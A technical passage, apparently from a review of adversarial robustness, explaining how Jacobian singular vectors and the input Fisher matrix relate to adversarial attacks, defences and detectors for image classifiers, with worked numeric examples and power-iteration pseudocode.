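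*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) derives this condition for regression, where the vector of prediction errors replaces p − y. Sun's networks imitate numerical solvers for physics equations, and the attack is designed to increase the difference between the network's output and the solver's. A large change in the error vector can reduce the error if it points back towards zero, but the spectral norm measures only the size of the change.

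Sun also measured the angles, using 25 inputs for each of six trained networks that model a simple fluid equation. The attack's final perturbation had an average absolute cosine of 0.76 with the loss gradient and 0.25 with v1, which correspond to angles of about 39 and 75 degrees. The inputs had 1,024 coordinates, and two random directions in that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025, so v1's alignment with the attack was weak but about ten times what chance would give. The 39-degree angle to the gradient isn't surprising, because the attack took steps of finite size through a nonlinear function, and the gradient at the start is accurate only for tiny steps.

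These are regression models, and the Jacobian is that of the difference between the network and the solver. The algebra also applies to image classifiers, but the angles don't carry over.

### The shortest route to another class

Another way to write the loss gradient shows why it can miss the nearest boundary. If A is the correct class, then

Jᵀ(p − y) = Σ p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_A)

where the sum runs over the rival classes and ∇z_k is the row of J for class k. Each rival pulls towards its own boundary, with a force proportional to its probability. In the small classifier, B pulls with 0.307 along +x2 and C with 0.186 along −x2, which leaves 0.121. If C's logit were also 0.5, the pulls would cancel and the loss gradient would be zero, although a boundary would lie only 0.5 away on either side. An attack that started exactly at the input would have no slope to follow. Projected gradient descent (PGD),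 an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each, usually starts from a random nearby point, and that would be enough to break the tie.

When two rival classes pull the loss gradient in partly different directions, it points between their boundaries. Suppose the Jacobian rows for A, B and C were (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the logits of B and C were both 0.5 below A's. The loss gradient would point along (1, 0), and a step in that direction would have to be 0.5 long to reach a boundary. A step along (1, 1) would reach B's boundary after only 0.35.

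The exact solution considers one rival at a time. A step δ closes the gap between A and class k by (∇z_k − ∇z_A)·δ. For a step of a given length, this is largest when δ points along the difference of the two gradients, so the shortest step that closes the gap has length

d_k = (z_A − z_k) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_A‖

The nearest class is the one with the smallest d_k. For the small classifier, d_k is 0.5/1 for B and 1/1 for C, so the best attack is a step of 0.5 along +x2. This solution specifies a sign, a length and a target class, which a singular vector does not.

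In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) turned the formula into the attack that the previous section used for comparison. They take the step that would be right for the linear model, recompute the gradients at the new point, and repeat until the label changes, because a network's boundaries are curved. The procedure tends to end exactly on the boundary, so they lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. They note that the method is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. The length of the perturbation it finds is still always an upper bound on the true distance, because that perturbation changes the label. Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise guarantee gives a lower bound on the same distance, and the two bounds agree where the network is linear.

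On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the picture's length, compared with 2.4% for an older method based on numerical optimisation. DeepFool took about 1.1 seconds per picture, while the older method took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every colour value by the same amount.

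That last comparison favours DeepFool, because the sign method limits the largest change to any single value and doesn't try to keep the Euclidean length small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also gave the sign method one step size for all pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop as soon as each picture's label changed. The comparison with the slow optimiser is more informative, and its lengths are almost the same as DeepFool's.

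### Worst case and chance

v1 often isn't the best attack, but comparing it with an arbitrary direction shows why researchers study it so closely.

Choose a unit vector δ at random in n dimensions. Its squared components along the right singular vectors average 1/n each, so the average of ‖Jδ‖² is the sum of the squared singular values divided by n. That sum is the square of the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. The root-mean-square gain of a random direction is therefore

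‖J‖_F / √n

For ten classes, J has at most ten non-zero singular values, none larger than σ1, so its Frobenius norm is at most √10 σ1. For an input of 3,072 colour values, the typical gain along a random direction is therefore at most √(10/3072) σ1, or about 5.7% of σ1. If one singular value dominates, the typical gain is about 1.8% of σ1. The chance that a random direction has a gain of at least half of σ1 is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, because at least a quarter of its squared length would have to lie within ten of the 3,072 dimensions.

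The two-dimensional example hides this completely. There the random gain is √(29/2) = 3.81, or 73% of σ1.

By the same calculation, a random direction typically changes the gap between two given logits at 1/√3072, or about 1/55, of the rate along the best direction, which is the shortest route to the boundary. If the nearest boundary is 0.1 away, random noise would typically need a length of about 5.5 to cross it, assuming the linear model holds that far. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses the same limit on the rank of J to argue that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure.

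When a model has as many outputs as inputs, the number of outputs no longer limits the rank, and a random direction has little effect only if most singular values are small. *JIVE* (2026) reports that random perturbations hardly changed the pictures produced by image generators. In two of the generators, the singular values fell off quickly, so most of a random perturbation lay in directions that barely affect the output. The paper therefore recommends using the top singular directions to produce more varied pictures.

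### Two nearly equal singular values

If σ1 and σ2 are equal, J stretches every unit vector in the plane of v1 and v2 by the same amount, so any of them can serve as v1. If σ1 is only slightly larger than σ2, v1 is unique, but a tiny change in J can rotate it by a large angle.

The stability of the singular vectors depends on the gap between neighbouring singular values. When JᵀJ = diag(27, 2), as in the small classifier, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns the top singular vector by 0.2 degrees. With 26.9 in place of the 2, the same addition turns it by 32 degrees, while σ1 only rises from 5.196 to 5.202. The spectral norm is stable whatever the gap, since changing J by a matrix E can't change σ1 by more than the spectral norm of E.

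Roth and colleagues assume that σ1 never exactly equals σ2, because numerical errors would break a tie. This is a reasonable way to make v1 unique, but when the two values are nearly equal, v1 can still differ greatly between two almost identical pictures, or for the same picture before and after a little more training.

The subspace that the leading vectors span, a plane when there are two, does remain stable. Sun uses this subspace in place of v1 when σ1 is repeated, and Sun's comparison of a trained network's Jacobian with that of the solver it imitates shows why it is useful. The top singular vectors are about 5 degrees apart and the fifth are 54 degrees apart, but the subspaces spanned by the leading eight almost coincide, with an average cosine of 0.98 between them. Someone who compared the vectors one by one would conclude that most of the two Jacobians' sensitive directions differ,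 when the main difference is in how those directions are ordered and mixed.

### Where measured attacks point

Roth and colleagues tested the link between attacks and singular vectors on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with seven convolutional layers, chose 200 test images at random, attacked each with ten steps of PGD, and computed every singular vector of a Jacobian at each image. They then measured the cosine between the perturbation and each right singular vector. The attacks aligned strongly with the leading vectors and progressively less with later ones. This held for ordinary training and for every robust training method they tried. As a control, they used the singular vectors of a random network, which showed no strong alignment.

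The Jacobian in this experiment is that of the last hidden layer. One more weight matrix maps that layer to the logits, and it can change which directions have the largest effect. The three-unit network is an extreme case, because near (1, 1) two hidden units copy x1 and x2 and the third is off. The hidden-layer Jacobian therefore has two singular values of 1 and no preferred direction, while the logit Jacobian has singular values of 5.20 and 1.41. A direction that changes the hidden layer a great deal may also have no effect on the logits, if the last weight matrix maps that change to zero.

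A second reason for caution is that each PGD step follows a gradient of the form Jᵀc, whose component along vi is σi times the overlap between c and the left singular vector ui. Even if these overlaps were random, the components would shrink with the singular values, so alignment would fall with rank for almost any c. The measurement is good evidence that attacks use the sensitive directions, but it doesn't show that v1 is the best of them, and the comparison didn't include a pure v1 attack.

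In another test, which used the Jacobian of the whole classifier, the alignment with v1 weakened as the perturbations grew longer, as expected when an attack leaves the region where the Jacobian at the starting point is accurate. The attacks in these experiments raised the cross-entropy loss, whereas the theorem in the same paper, discussed below with training, concerns attacks that maximise a distance between logits. For Euclidean distances, v1 is the solution to that problem.

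Attacks also spread over several directions in other measurements. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) plots how closely attacks align with 20 singular directions. One example attack aligns mostly with the first, fourth and fourteenth. Attacks on the ordinary network use all 20 directions, while attacks on a compressible network, in which a few directions account for most of the strength, concentrate on those few. This fits the formula for the loss gradient, since the larger σ1 is relative to the other singular values, the larger the other directions' overlaps must be relative to v1's to turn an attack away from v1.

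### Singular vectors as probes of perception

Vision scientists who use artificial networks as models of human sight want to know which small change to a picture should be most visible. If a viewer notices changes through the outputs of some layer, the most visible change is the one that moves those outputs furthest, and v1 of that layer's Jacobian gives exactly this change.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) turned this into an experiment in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They assumed that every output of the layer carries the same amount of random noise. The smallest distortion a viewer can notice along vi should then be proportional to 1/σi, so the right singular vector with the largest singular value gives the most noticeable distortion and the one with the smallest gives the least noticeable. If those two singular values differ by a factor of 50, people should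 need 50 times as much of the second distortion as of the first to notice it.

The experimenters showed volunteers one of six photographs and a distorted copy, for one second each in random order, and asked which looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, they calculated the threshold strength at which the volunteer chose correctly 75% of the time. They scored each model by the ratio of the thresholds for its two distortions. A good model should produce one distortion that people see easily and another that they hardly see.

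Early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, did better on this test than deep ones. The "most noticeable" distortions became easier to see with depth, but the "least noticeable" ones generally did too. The deep layers had therefore become insensitive to changes that people see clearly. This may be partly because the sixth layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some input directions must have no effect on those outputs.

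Berardino and colleagues then trained several models to predict people's ratings of distorted pictures. On held-out ratings, a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, slightly better than the 0.82 reached by a 12-parameter model of an early stage of the visual pathway. But the 12-parameter model did clearly better on the singular-vector test, which had 19 volunteers. Ordinary test pictures rarely contain the changes for which two models' predictions differ most, but the extreme singular vectors provide them.

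*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the test can't distinguish two models whose most and least noticeable distortions are similar, because it uses none of the singular vectors in between.

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compares whole sets of singular vectors. Its models predict brain activity by feeding the output of a fixed image network into a linear formula fitted to scans of four people looking at photographs. The outputs are the predicted responses of 50 small patches of brain tissue in a region that responds to faces, bodies or places. The Jacobian therefore has 50 rows and about 150,000 columns.

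Models built on different standard networks predicted the scans about equally well, but the cosine between their top right singular vectors was close to zero. Their full 50-dimensional subspaces also overlapped little, so the models do respond to different changes. The cosine alone would not have shown this, because near-ties between singular values can turn v1 a long way without changing much else. Models built on networks with adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) overlapped more with one another. Some of that agreement may come from architecture, because those networks are all ResNet-50s, while the standard ones mostly differ in architecture.

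McNeal and Ratan Murty also compare v1 with the gradient for an attacker who wants to change a single output. If g is the gradient of that output, a small step along g changes the output by ‖g‖ per unit of length. A small step along v1 changes it by ‖g‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between g and v1, which is at most ‖g‖. They therefore used gradients for their attacks and singular vectors for comparing models. With the adversarially trained networks and larger perturbations, the attacks produced changes that a person can recognise. Raising the predicted response of the face region made parts of a picture look more like a face, and lowering it removed face-like features. They predict that these pictures would change the activity of a real brain in the same way, but they have not yet tested this.

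## Measuring the change in predicted probabilities instead of raw scores

With two classes and logits (0, 0), raising the second logit by 1 lifts that class's probability from 50% to 73%. With logits (10, 0), the same increase lifts it only from 0.005% to 0.012%. The two logit changes have the same length, so distinguishing them requires measuring the change in probabilities, because the spectral norm of J is based only on the length of the logit change, with or without centring.

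### From the KL divergence to the Fisher matrix

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p holds the probabilities before the input change and q the probabilities after it, then

KL = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the input change δ changes the logits by Δ = Jδ. Softmax then gives q_k = p_k e^(Δ_k) / Σ_j p_j e^(Δ_j), and substituting this into the definition leaves

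KL = ln(Σ p_k e^(Δ_k)) − Σ p_kΔ_k

For small Δ, expand the exponential and the logarithm to second order. The first-order terms cancel, and what remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability:

KL ≈ ½ [Σ p_kΔ_k² − (Σ p_kΔ_k)²] = ½ Δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Δ

Putting Jδ back in place of Δ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the input Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column per input coordinate. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which a small step of fixed length changes the probabilities most. Curvature in the network affects the divergence only at third order, because the first-order terms cancel.

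*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that F is the covariance matrix of a random row of J, where each class's row is chosen with that class's probability in p. Adding the same vector to every row shifts their average by that vector but leaves the covariance unchanged, so F is unaffected by changes common to all logits. Because F is the covariance of K rows, its rank is at most K − 1, which is 9 for CIFAR-10.

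In the small classifier, p is about (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) and the average row is (3, 0.121). The x1 entries are all 3, so they have no variance. The x2 entries are 0, 1 and −1, with a variance of 0.479. Therefore

F = diag(0, 0.479)

F's top eigenvector is (0, 1), the direction that leads to B, whereas v1 of the raw Jacobian is (1, 0). F also gives little weight to x3 in the earlier case, where C's logit was −10 and this third input raised it by 5 per unit. The centred Jacobian's v1 pointed almost along x3, but F's diagonal entry for x3 is only 0.0003, against 0.235 for x2, because C's probability is about one in 100,000.

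F doesn't show whether a step is harmful, because the KL divergence doesn't depend on which class is correct. The step of 0.5 along +x2 that ties B with A has a true KL divergence of 0.058 (the formula gives 0.060). A step of the same size along −x2 leaves the loss unchanged but has a slightly larger divergence, 0.060. F's top eigenvector has the same sign problem as v1.

### How large F can be

The matrix in the middle, S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, is the softmax Jacobian from the opening section, whose spectral norm never exceeds 1/2. Gershgorin's theorem gives a bound that also depends on p. For a symmetric matrix, it places every eigenvalue in at least one interval centred on a diagonal entry, with a half-width equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Row k of S has p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal, and its other entries have absolute values that also add up to p_k(1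 − p_k). The interval therefore runs from 0 to 2p_k(1 − p_k), and

λmax(S) ≤ 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) ≤ 1/2

since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. Multiplying by J on both sides can add at most a factor of σ1², so

λmax(F) ≤ 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) σ1² ≤ σ1²/2

σ1 appears squared in the bound because the eigenvalues of F are squared sensitivities. For the small classifier, the bound is 13.5, far above the true value of 0.479, because x1 determines σ1 but contributes nothing to F. The centred Jacobian gives the same F, but its σ1² is 2, so the bound drops to 1.0.

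Zhang and colleagues omit the factor 2 from the bound in the body of their paper but include it in the appendix, where they prove the bound. An example with two equally likely classes shows that the factor is necessary. With p = (1/2, 1/2), S has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. Multiplying S by (1, −1) gives (1/2, −1/2), so S has an eigenvalue of 1/2, while max p(1 − p) is 1/4. If J is the identity matrix, F equals S and σ1 is 1, so the bound without the 2 would require 1/2 to be at most 1/4.

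### Confident predictions make F vanish

If the classifier is nearly certain, every p_k(1 − p_k) is close to zero, so the bound forces F towards zero unless J grows fast enough to compensate. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) shows that for logistic regression with weights θ, the largest divergence within a distance ε is about ½p(1 − p)ε²‖θ‖², which contains the same factor.

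This would be a useful property if confidence implied distance from the boundary, but it doesn't. Multiply all the small classifier's logits by a constant. The predictions and the boundaries stay exactly where they are, but the other quantities change:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of A | σ1 | Largest eigenvalue of F | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 5.20 | 0.479 | 0.5 |
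| 4 | 0.867 | 20.8 | 1.97 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 104 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.999999998 | 208 | 0.0000033 | 0.5 |

The scale affects F but cancels out of the guaranteed radius. With a multiplier of 20, F at the starting point predicts a divergence of 0.0023 for the step that reaches the boundary. The true divergence is 0.69, about 300 times as large.

In Zhang and colleagues' formula for this, the largest eigenvalue for a confident prediction with margin m is about e^(−m)G², where G is the length of the margin's gradient. Their main text nevertheless describes confident regions as stable and robust. This is true in a small enough neighbourhood, but the table shows that it can fail well before the nearest boundary.

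When one rival class is much more likely than the others, F's top eigenvector points along the gradient of the gap to that rival, however small the eigenvalue. If the prediction is correct, the loss gradient points along the same line and shrinks with the eigenvalue.

### Virtual adversarial training

F's top eigenvector first became popular as a way to learn from unlabelled data. An attack that raises the loss needs to know the correct class. The KL divergence compares a classifier's prediction with its own prediction nearby, so it works on any input. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, call the resulting perturbation "virtual" because the predicted probabilities take the place of a label. At each training step, their algorithm does the following for every input:

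1. Draw a random direction d of length one.
2. Move the input by ξd, with ξ set to 0.000001, and compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the input change.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε.
4. Add the KL divergence that this perturbation causes to the training loss, and update the weights while holding the perturbation fixed.

The tiny move in step 2 is necessary because the divergence has its minimum at the input, where its gradient is zero. At ξd the gradient is approximately ξFd. Rescaling removes ξ, so one backpropagation pass multiplies d by F without forming F. This is one round of power iteration, the subject of the next section. One round is enough in the small classifier, where multiplying the starting direction (0.6, 0.8) by F gives (0, 0.383), which rescales to (0, 1).

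For small ε, the penalty is about ½ε²λmax(F). If step 2 is left out, the perturbation is random and the average penalty depends on the sum of F's eigenvalues divided by the number of input coordinates. Miyato and colleagues trained networks both ways. These are their test error rates in percent, with lower being better:

| Task | Random direction | One power step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84 | 0.64 |
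| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| Street View house numbers, 1,000 labels | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56 | 14.87 |

Without either penalty, the error on MNIST with all labels was 1.11%. More power steps did not reduce the error of a larger CIFAR-10 network, which was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue must be far larger than the second, and warn that this may not hold for other data or models. The rank of F could also explain the result. For ten classes, a single multiplication by F removes every part of the random vector outside a space of at most nine dimensions, so most of the gain over random noise would come from the first step even if the nine remaining eigenvalues were equal.

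Saturation affects this method less than it would affect a direct penalty on F's largest eigenvalue, because step 4 uses the actual divergence at distance ε. If a decision boundary lies within that distance in the chosen direction, the penalty is large even where F is tiny.

All these error rates are for unmodified images. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* notes that the method is meant to smooth a model during training, not to cause misclassification. Miyato and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network made far fewer mistakes on virtual adversarial examples than an ordinary network did. But the same procedure generated both these examples and the training perturbations, so the test gives little evidence about how the network would handle stronger attacks.

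### The eigenvector as an attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the same direction to attack classifiers. Their matrix equals the one in the 2015 paper on virtual adversarial training, because both papers expand the same divergence around the same input, although Zhao and colleagues state that the two matrices differ.

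Their one-step spectral attack starts with a random unit vector η. If h_k is the input gradient of the loss for class k, then F is the sum of p_k h_k h_kᵀ, and multiplying η by it only takes dot products:

Fη = Σ p_k (h_k · η) h_k

The attack repeats this multiplication, rescaling η each time, until η converges, and then sets the length of η. To resolve the sign, it uses −η if adding η doesn't raise the loss. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Zhao and colleagues randomly drew about 200 classes according to p, which cut the time from 48 seconds to about 3.

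They then searched for the shortest perturbation along each attack's direction that changed the prediction. The comparison is with a single step along the loss gradient:

| Data | Gradient: mean length | Gradient: fooled | Spectral: mean length | Spectral: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 94.98% | 1.80 | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 95.21% | 1.06 | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

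The spectral attack is better on MNIST, but the difference on ImageNet is negligible. That would be expected if most predictions were confident and had one main rival, since the two directions then nearly coincide. The spectral attack has a clear advantage in the earlier case where B and C tie and the loss gradient is zero, because F still has the eigenvector (0, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.55. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their attack with DeepFool.

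They also plotted this shortest length against the largest eigenvalue for 800 test images, and it fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. The formula for confident predictions, λ ≈ e^(−m)G², explains why. It gives ln λ ≈ 2 ln G − m, and the distance to the boundary is about m/G, so among images with a similar G, a smaller eigenvalue means a larger margin and a greater distance. Saturation can therefore make the eigenvalue informative within one network but unreliable for comparing networks whose logits have different scales.

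### The eigenvalues as a detector

An attacked picture often lies just past a boundary, where the classifier is uncertain and F is large. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to recognise attacked pictures from the 20 largest eigenvalues of F. With ten classes, F has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so at least eleven of the 20 features carried no information.

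They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random unattacked one. Against five attacks, the AUC ranged from 93% to 99% on MNIST and from 80% to 99% on CIFAR-10. The detector beat a combination of two earlier methods in nine of the ten comparisons. On MNIST, detectors trained on one attack and tested on another had AUCs between 89% and 99%.

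None of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector, but saturation suggests a way to do so. With the small classifier's logits multiplied by 20, the largest eigenvalue rises from 0.018 at the input to 100 at the boundary. After a step of 0.9 it is back down to 0.13, and the classifier predicts B with 99.97% probability. An attacker who can take a longer step can look for a point where the eigenvalues are ordinary again. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showing that attackers can get past many detectors by changing the attack's objective.

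### A defence that lost the Jacobian

If large eigenvalues make a classifier vulnerable, training could penalise them. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, set out to do this, but the penalty they ended up with is quite different. They write F as PᵀDP, where P is the Jacobian of the probabilities and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_k. To avoid working with a huge matrix, they keep D and drop P. They then replace D's largest eigenvalue with the sum of all its eigenvalues, so the penalty becomes

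Σ 1/p_k

This penalty contains no input gradient. It is smallest when all classes are equally likely, so it only discourages confidence. With two classes, it falls from 101 to 4 as the probabilities move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5), while the largest eigenvalue of S rises from 0.02 to 0.5. For a fixed logit Jacobian J, the penalty is therefore smallest at the probabilities where F is largest. It might still help if the network becomes less confident by shrinking its logits, since that shrinks J too.

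On MNIST, the defence kept accuracy on clean digits at 98.8%. With perturbations of length 6, which is very large for these pictures, the spectral attack fooled the defended network on fewer than 10% of digits, but three other one-step attacks fooled it on more than 60%. Robustness has to be judged by the strongest attack, and much of the spectral attack's low success rate probably comes from its no longer finding good directions. Nine attacks that search for small perturbations provide better evidence. They needed perturbations about 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as on the undefended network, which is a real but modest improvement.

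### Later work

Some later methods replace the second-order approximation with a full distance between predictions. In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) penalise the Fisher-Rao distance between the probabilities for a clean input and a perturbed one. This is the length of the shortest path between the two sets of probabilities, with length defined by F's counterpart for probabilities. It equals 2 arccos(Σ√(p_k q_k)), and for a small input change δ its square is approximately δᵀFδ. The distance never exceeds π, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

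*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) proposes a measure that doesn't change when the inputs are rescaled. It divides the squared change in the loss by the squared distance that F assigns to the same step, and takes the largest ratio. On MNIST, this identified artificially overlapped digits with better precision than the length of the loss gradient did. But when inputs far outnumber classes, the ratio normally equals exactly (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This value doesn't depend on the Jacobian, so it doesn't measure how far away a boundary is.

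*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) adapts the search from virtual adversarial training to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, and *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses it to choose which sentences people should label next. The detector in Martin and Elster's *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) sounds similar to Zhao and colleagues', but its matrix uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead of its input.

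In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues return to the eigenvector itself. For CIFAR-10, they find it from a 10 by 10 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as F. They then change every colour value by 8/255, up or down according to the sign of the eigenvector's corresponding entry, and train on the resulting images. They report better robustness than existing methods on three image collections.

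Their motivation is that ordinary attacks often produce "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Following F's eigenvector can also produce harmless steps, such as the one along −x2 in the small classifier. Zhao and colleagues' attack would reject that sign after checking the loss, but Wei and colleagues' algorithm doesn't make this check.

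## Estimating the largest singular value by power iteration

Virtual adversarial training multiplies a random direction by F once and rescales the result. Power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's top eigenvector, repeats that step until the direction stops changing. With JᵀJ in place of F, the direction converges to v1, and the length of Jv1 is the spectral norm of J.

For CIFAR-10, JᵀJ has more than nine million entries, but power iteration doesn't require forming the matrix. Multiplying a vector by J and then by Jᵀ gives the same result as multiplying it by JᵀJ.

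### The algorithm

1. Draw a random vector v with the same shape as the input, and rescale it to length one.
2. Compute Jv. Its length is the current estimate of σ1.
3. Divide Jv by its length to get u.
4. Compute Jᵀu and divide it by its length to get the new v.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

In the pseudocode below, `jvp` returns Jv and `vjp` returns Jᵀu for a classifier f at input x:

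```
v = random_normal(shape of x);  v = v / norm(v)
s = 0
repeat up to T times:
    w = jvp(f, x, v)
    s_new = norm(w)
    u = w / s_new
    if s_new - s <= tol * s_new:  return s_new, u, v
    s = s_new
    z = vjp(f, x, u)
    v = z / norm(z)
return norm(jvp(f, x, v)), u, v
```

In the small classifier, JᵀJ = diag(27, 2), so it's easy to follow the rounds by hand from v = (1, 1)/√2:

| Rounds | v | Estimate ‖Jv‖ | Shortfall from 5.1962 |
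|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| 1 | (0.997, 0.074) | 5.183 | 0.013 |
| 2 | (0.99998, 0.005) | 5.1961 | 0.00007 |

The length of Jᵀu in step 4 is also an estimate, and it requires no extra product. It always lies between the estimates before and after it, and in the first round it is 5.03. Roth and colleagues use this length as their estimate and write it as uᵀJv.

The rescaling only keeps the numbers in range. Without it, the x1 component here would grow 27-fold per round and overflow a 16-bit floating-point number, whose maximum is 65,504, after four rounds.

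### Where the two products come from

Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to every operation in a program. Each of its two modes supplies one of the products.

Forward mode computes Jv by tracking each intermediate value together with the rate at which it changes as the input moves along v. In the three-unit network at (1, 1), with v = (1, 1)/√2, the three hidden sums change at rates of 0.707, 0.707 and 1.414. The third unit is off, so its rate becomes zero. The logits then change at rates of 2.12, 2.83 and 1.41. These rates are the entries of Jv, which has length 3.81.

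Reverse mode, also called backpropagation, computes Jᵀu, the gradient of the sum of the logits weighted by the entries of u. It starts with these weights and works backwards through the network. With the vector u from the forward pass, (0.557, 0.743, 0.371), it gives (5.01, 0.37).

According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for automatic differentiation, a Jacobian-vector product (forward mode) or a vector-Jacobian product (reverse mode) takes about three times the arithmetic of running the network once. Forward mode can discard each layer's values as it goes, but reverse mode has to keep them for the backward pass, so its memory use grows with the network's depth.

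In software that offers only reverse mode, two reverse passes can produce Jv. In the blog post *A new trick*, j-towns (2017) defines g(w) = Jᵀw, with the input x held fixed. This function is linear in w, so its Jacobian is Jᵀ for every value of w. A reverse pass through g multiplies v by the transpose of that Jacobian, which gives Jv.

The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.autograd.functional.jvp* calls this the double backwards trick and recommends the library's forward mode instead because it is faster. For piecewise-linear networks, *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) reports a method that is about twice as fast on average.

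Another substitute for forward mode is to run the network at two nearby inputs:

Jv ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h

If the step size h is too large, the network's curvature or a change of masks makes the estimate inaccurate. In the three-unit network, the estimate along (1, 1)/√2 is exact up to h = 0.71, where the third unit switches on. With h = 1, the estimated rate of change of C is 2.24 instead of 1.41. If h is too small, rounding error dominates. Near a logit of 10, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart. Dividing by h turns this gap into an error of about 0.001 for h = 0.001, but about 1 for h = 0.000001.

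The two-sided difference (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / (2h) cancels the leading curvature error. Zhang and colleagues use it with h = 0.001 for networks whose gradients they can't access. The one-sided and two-sided differences both replace only Jv, so step 4 still needs a reverse pass.

### How fast the estimate converges

Write the starting vector as a1v1 + a2v2 + …. Each round multiplies the component along vi by σi², so after k rounds, v points along

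σ1^(2k) a1v1 + σ2^(2k) a2v2 + …

Each round shrinks the component along v2 by a factor of (σ2/σ1)² relative to the component along v1, and the other components shrink at least as fast. In the small classifier this factor is 2/27, or 0.074, which matches the second coordinate of v in the table.

The estimate converges faster than the vector. If only two singular values matter and a fraction q of v's squared length lies along v2, then ‖Jv‖² = σ1² − (σ1² − σ2²)q. Once v is close to v1, each round multiplies q by about (σ2/σ1)⁴. For the small classifier this factor is 0.0055, so one round reduces the shortfall from 0.013 to 0.00007.

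Now suppose that σ2/σ1 = 0.99. The unwanted component shrinks by only 2% per round. If the two components start out equal, it takes about 230 rounds to reduce the unwanted one to a hundredth of the component along v1. After 50 rounds, v is still 20 degrees away from v1. But the estimate of σ1 is only 0.5% too low at the start and 0.12% too low after 50 rounds, because every direction in the plane of v1 and v2 has a gain of at least 0.99σ1. Stopping early in this case therefore gives an accurate spectral norm but not an accurate v1.

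The starting vector matters as well. In 3,072 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/55 along v1. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) shows that power iteration may therefore make no progress for about log(2n)/(2γ) rounds, where n is the number of dimensions and γ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, relative to the largest. For JᵀJ with σ2/σ1 = 0.99, γ is about 0.02, so the delay is about 220 rounds. A second bound, which doesn't rely on a gap, puts the delay at about log √(2n), or four rounds, but progress after that is slower.

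These numbers are too high for a classifier with ten classes. As with F, the first multiplication removes every part of the starting vector outside a small space, here of at most ten dimensions. The remaining part is equally likely to point in any direction within that space, so n is effectively 10, and the two delays drop to about 75 rounds and 1.5 rounds.

*Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices* (2026) replaces n with the starting vector's actual overlap with v1. If c is the squared cosine of the angle between them, then log(1/c)/(2ε) rounds are enough to bring the relative error in σ1² below ε, however close σ2 is to σ1. For an error of 1%, this takes 115 rounds if c = 1/10 and 35 if c = 1/2. A good initial guess, such as the v1 of an almost identical input, can therefore save many rounds.

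### Why stopping early understates sensitivity

Every unit vector gives a lower bound on σ1, so an unfinished run always makes the classifier look less sensitive than it is.

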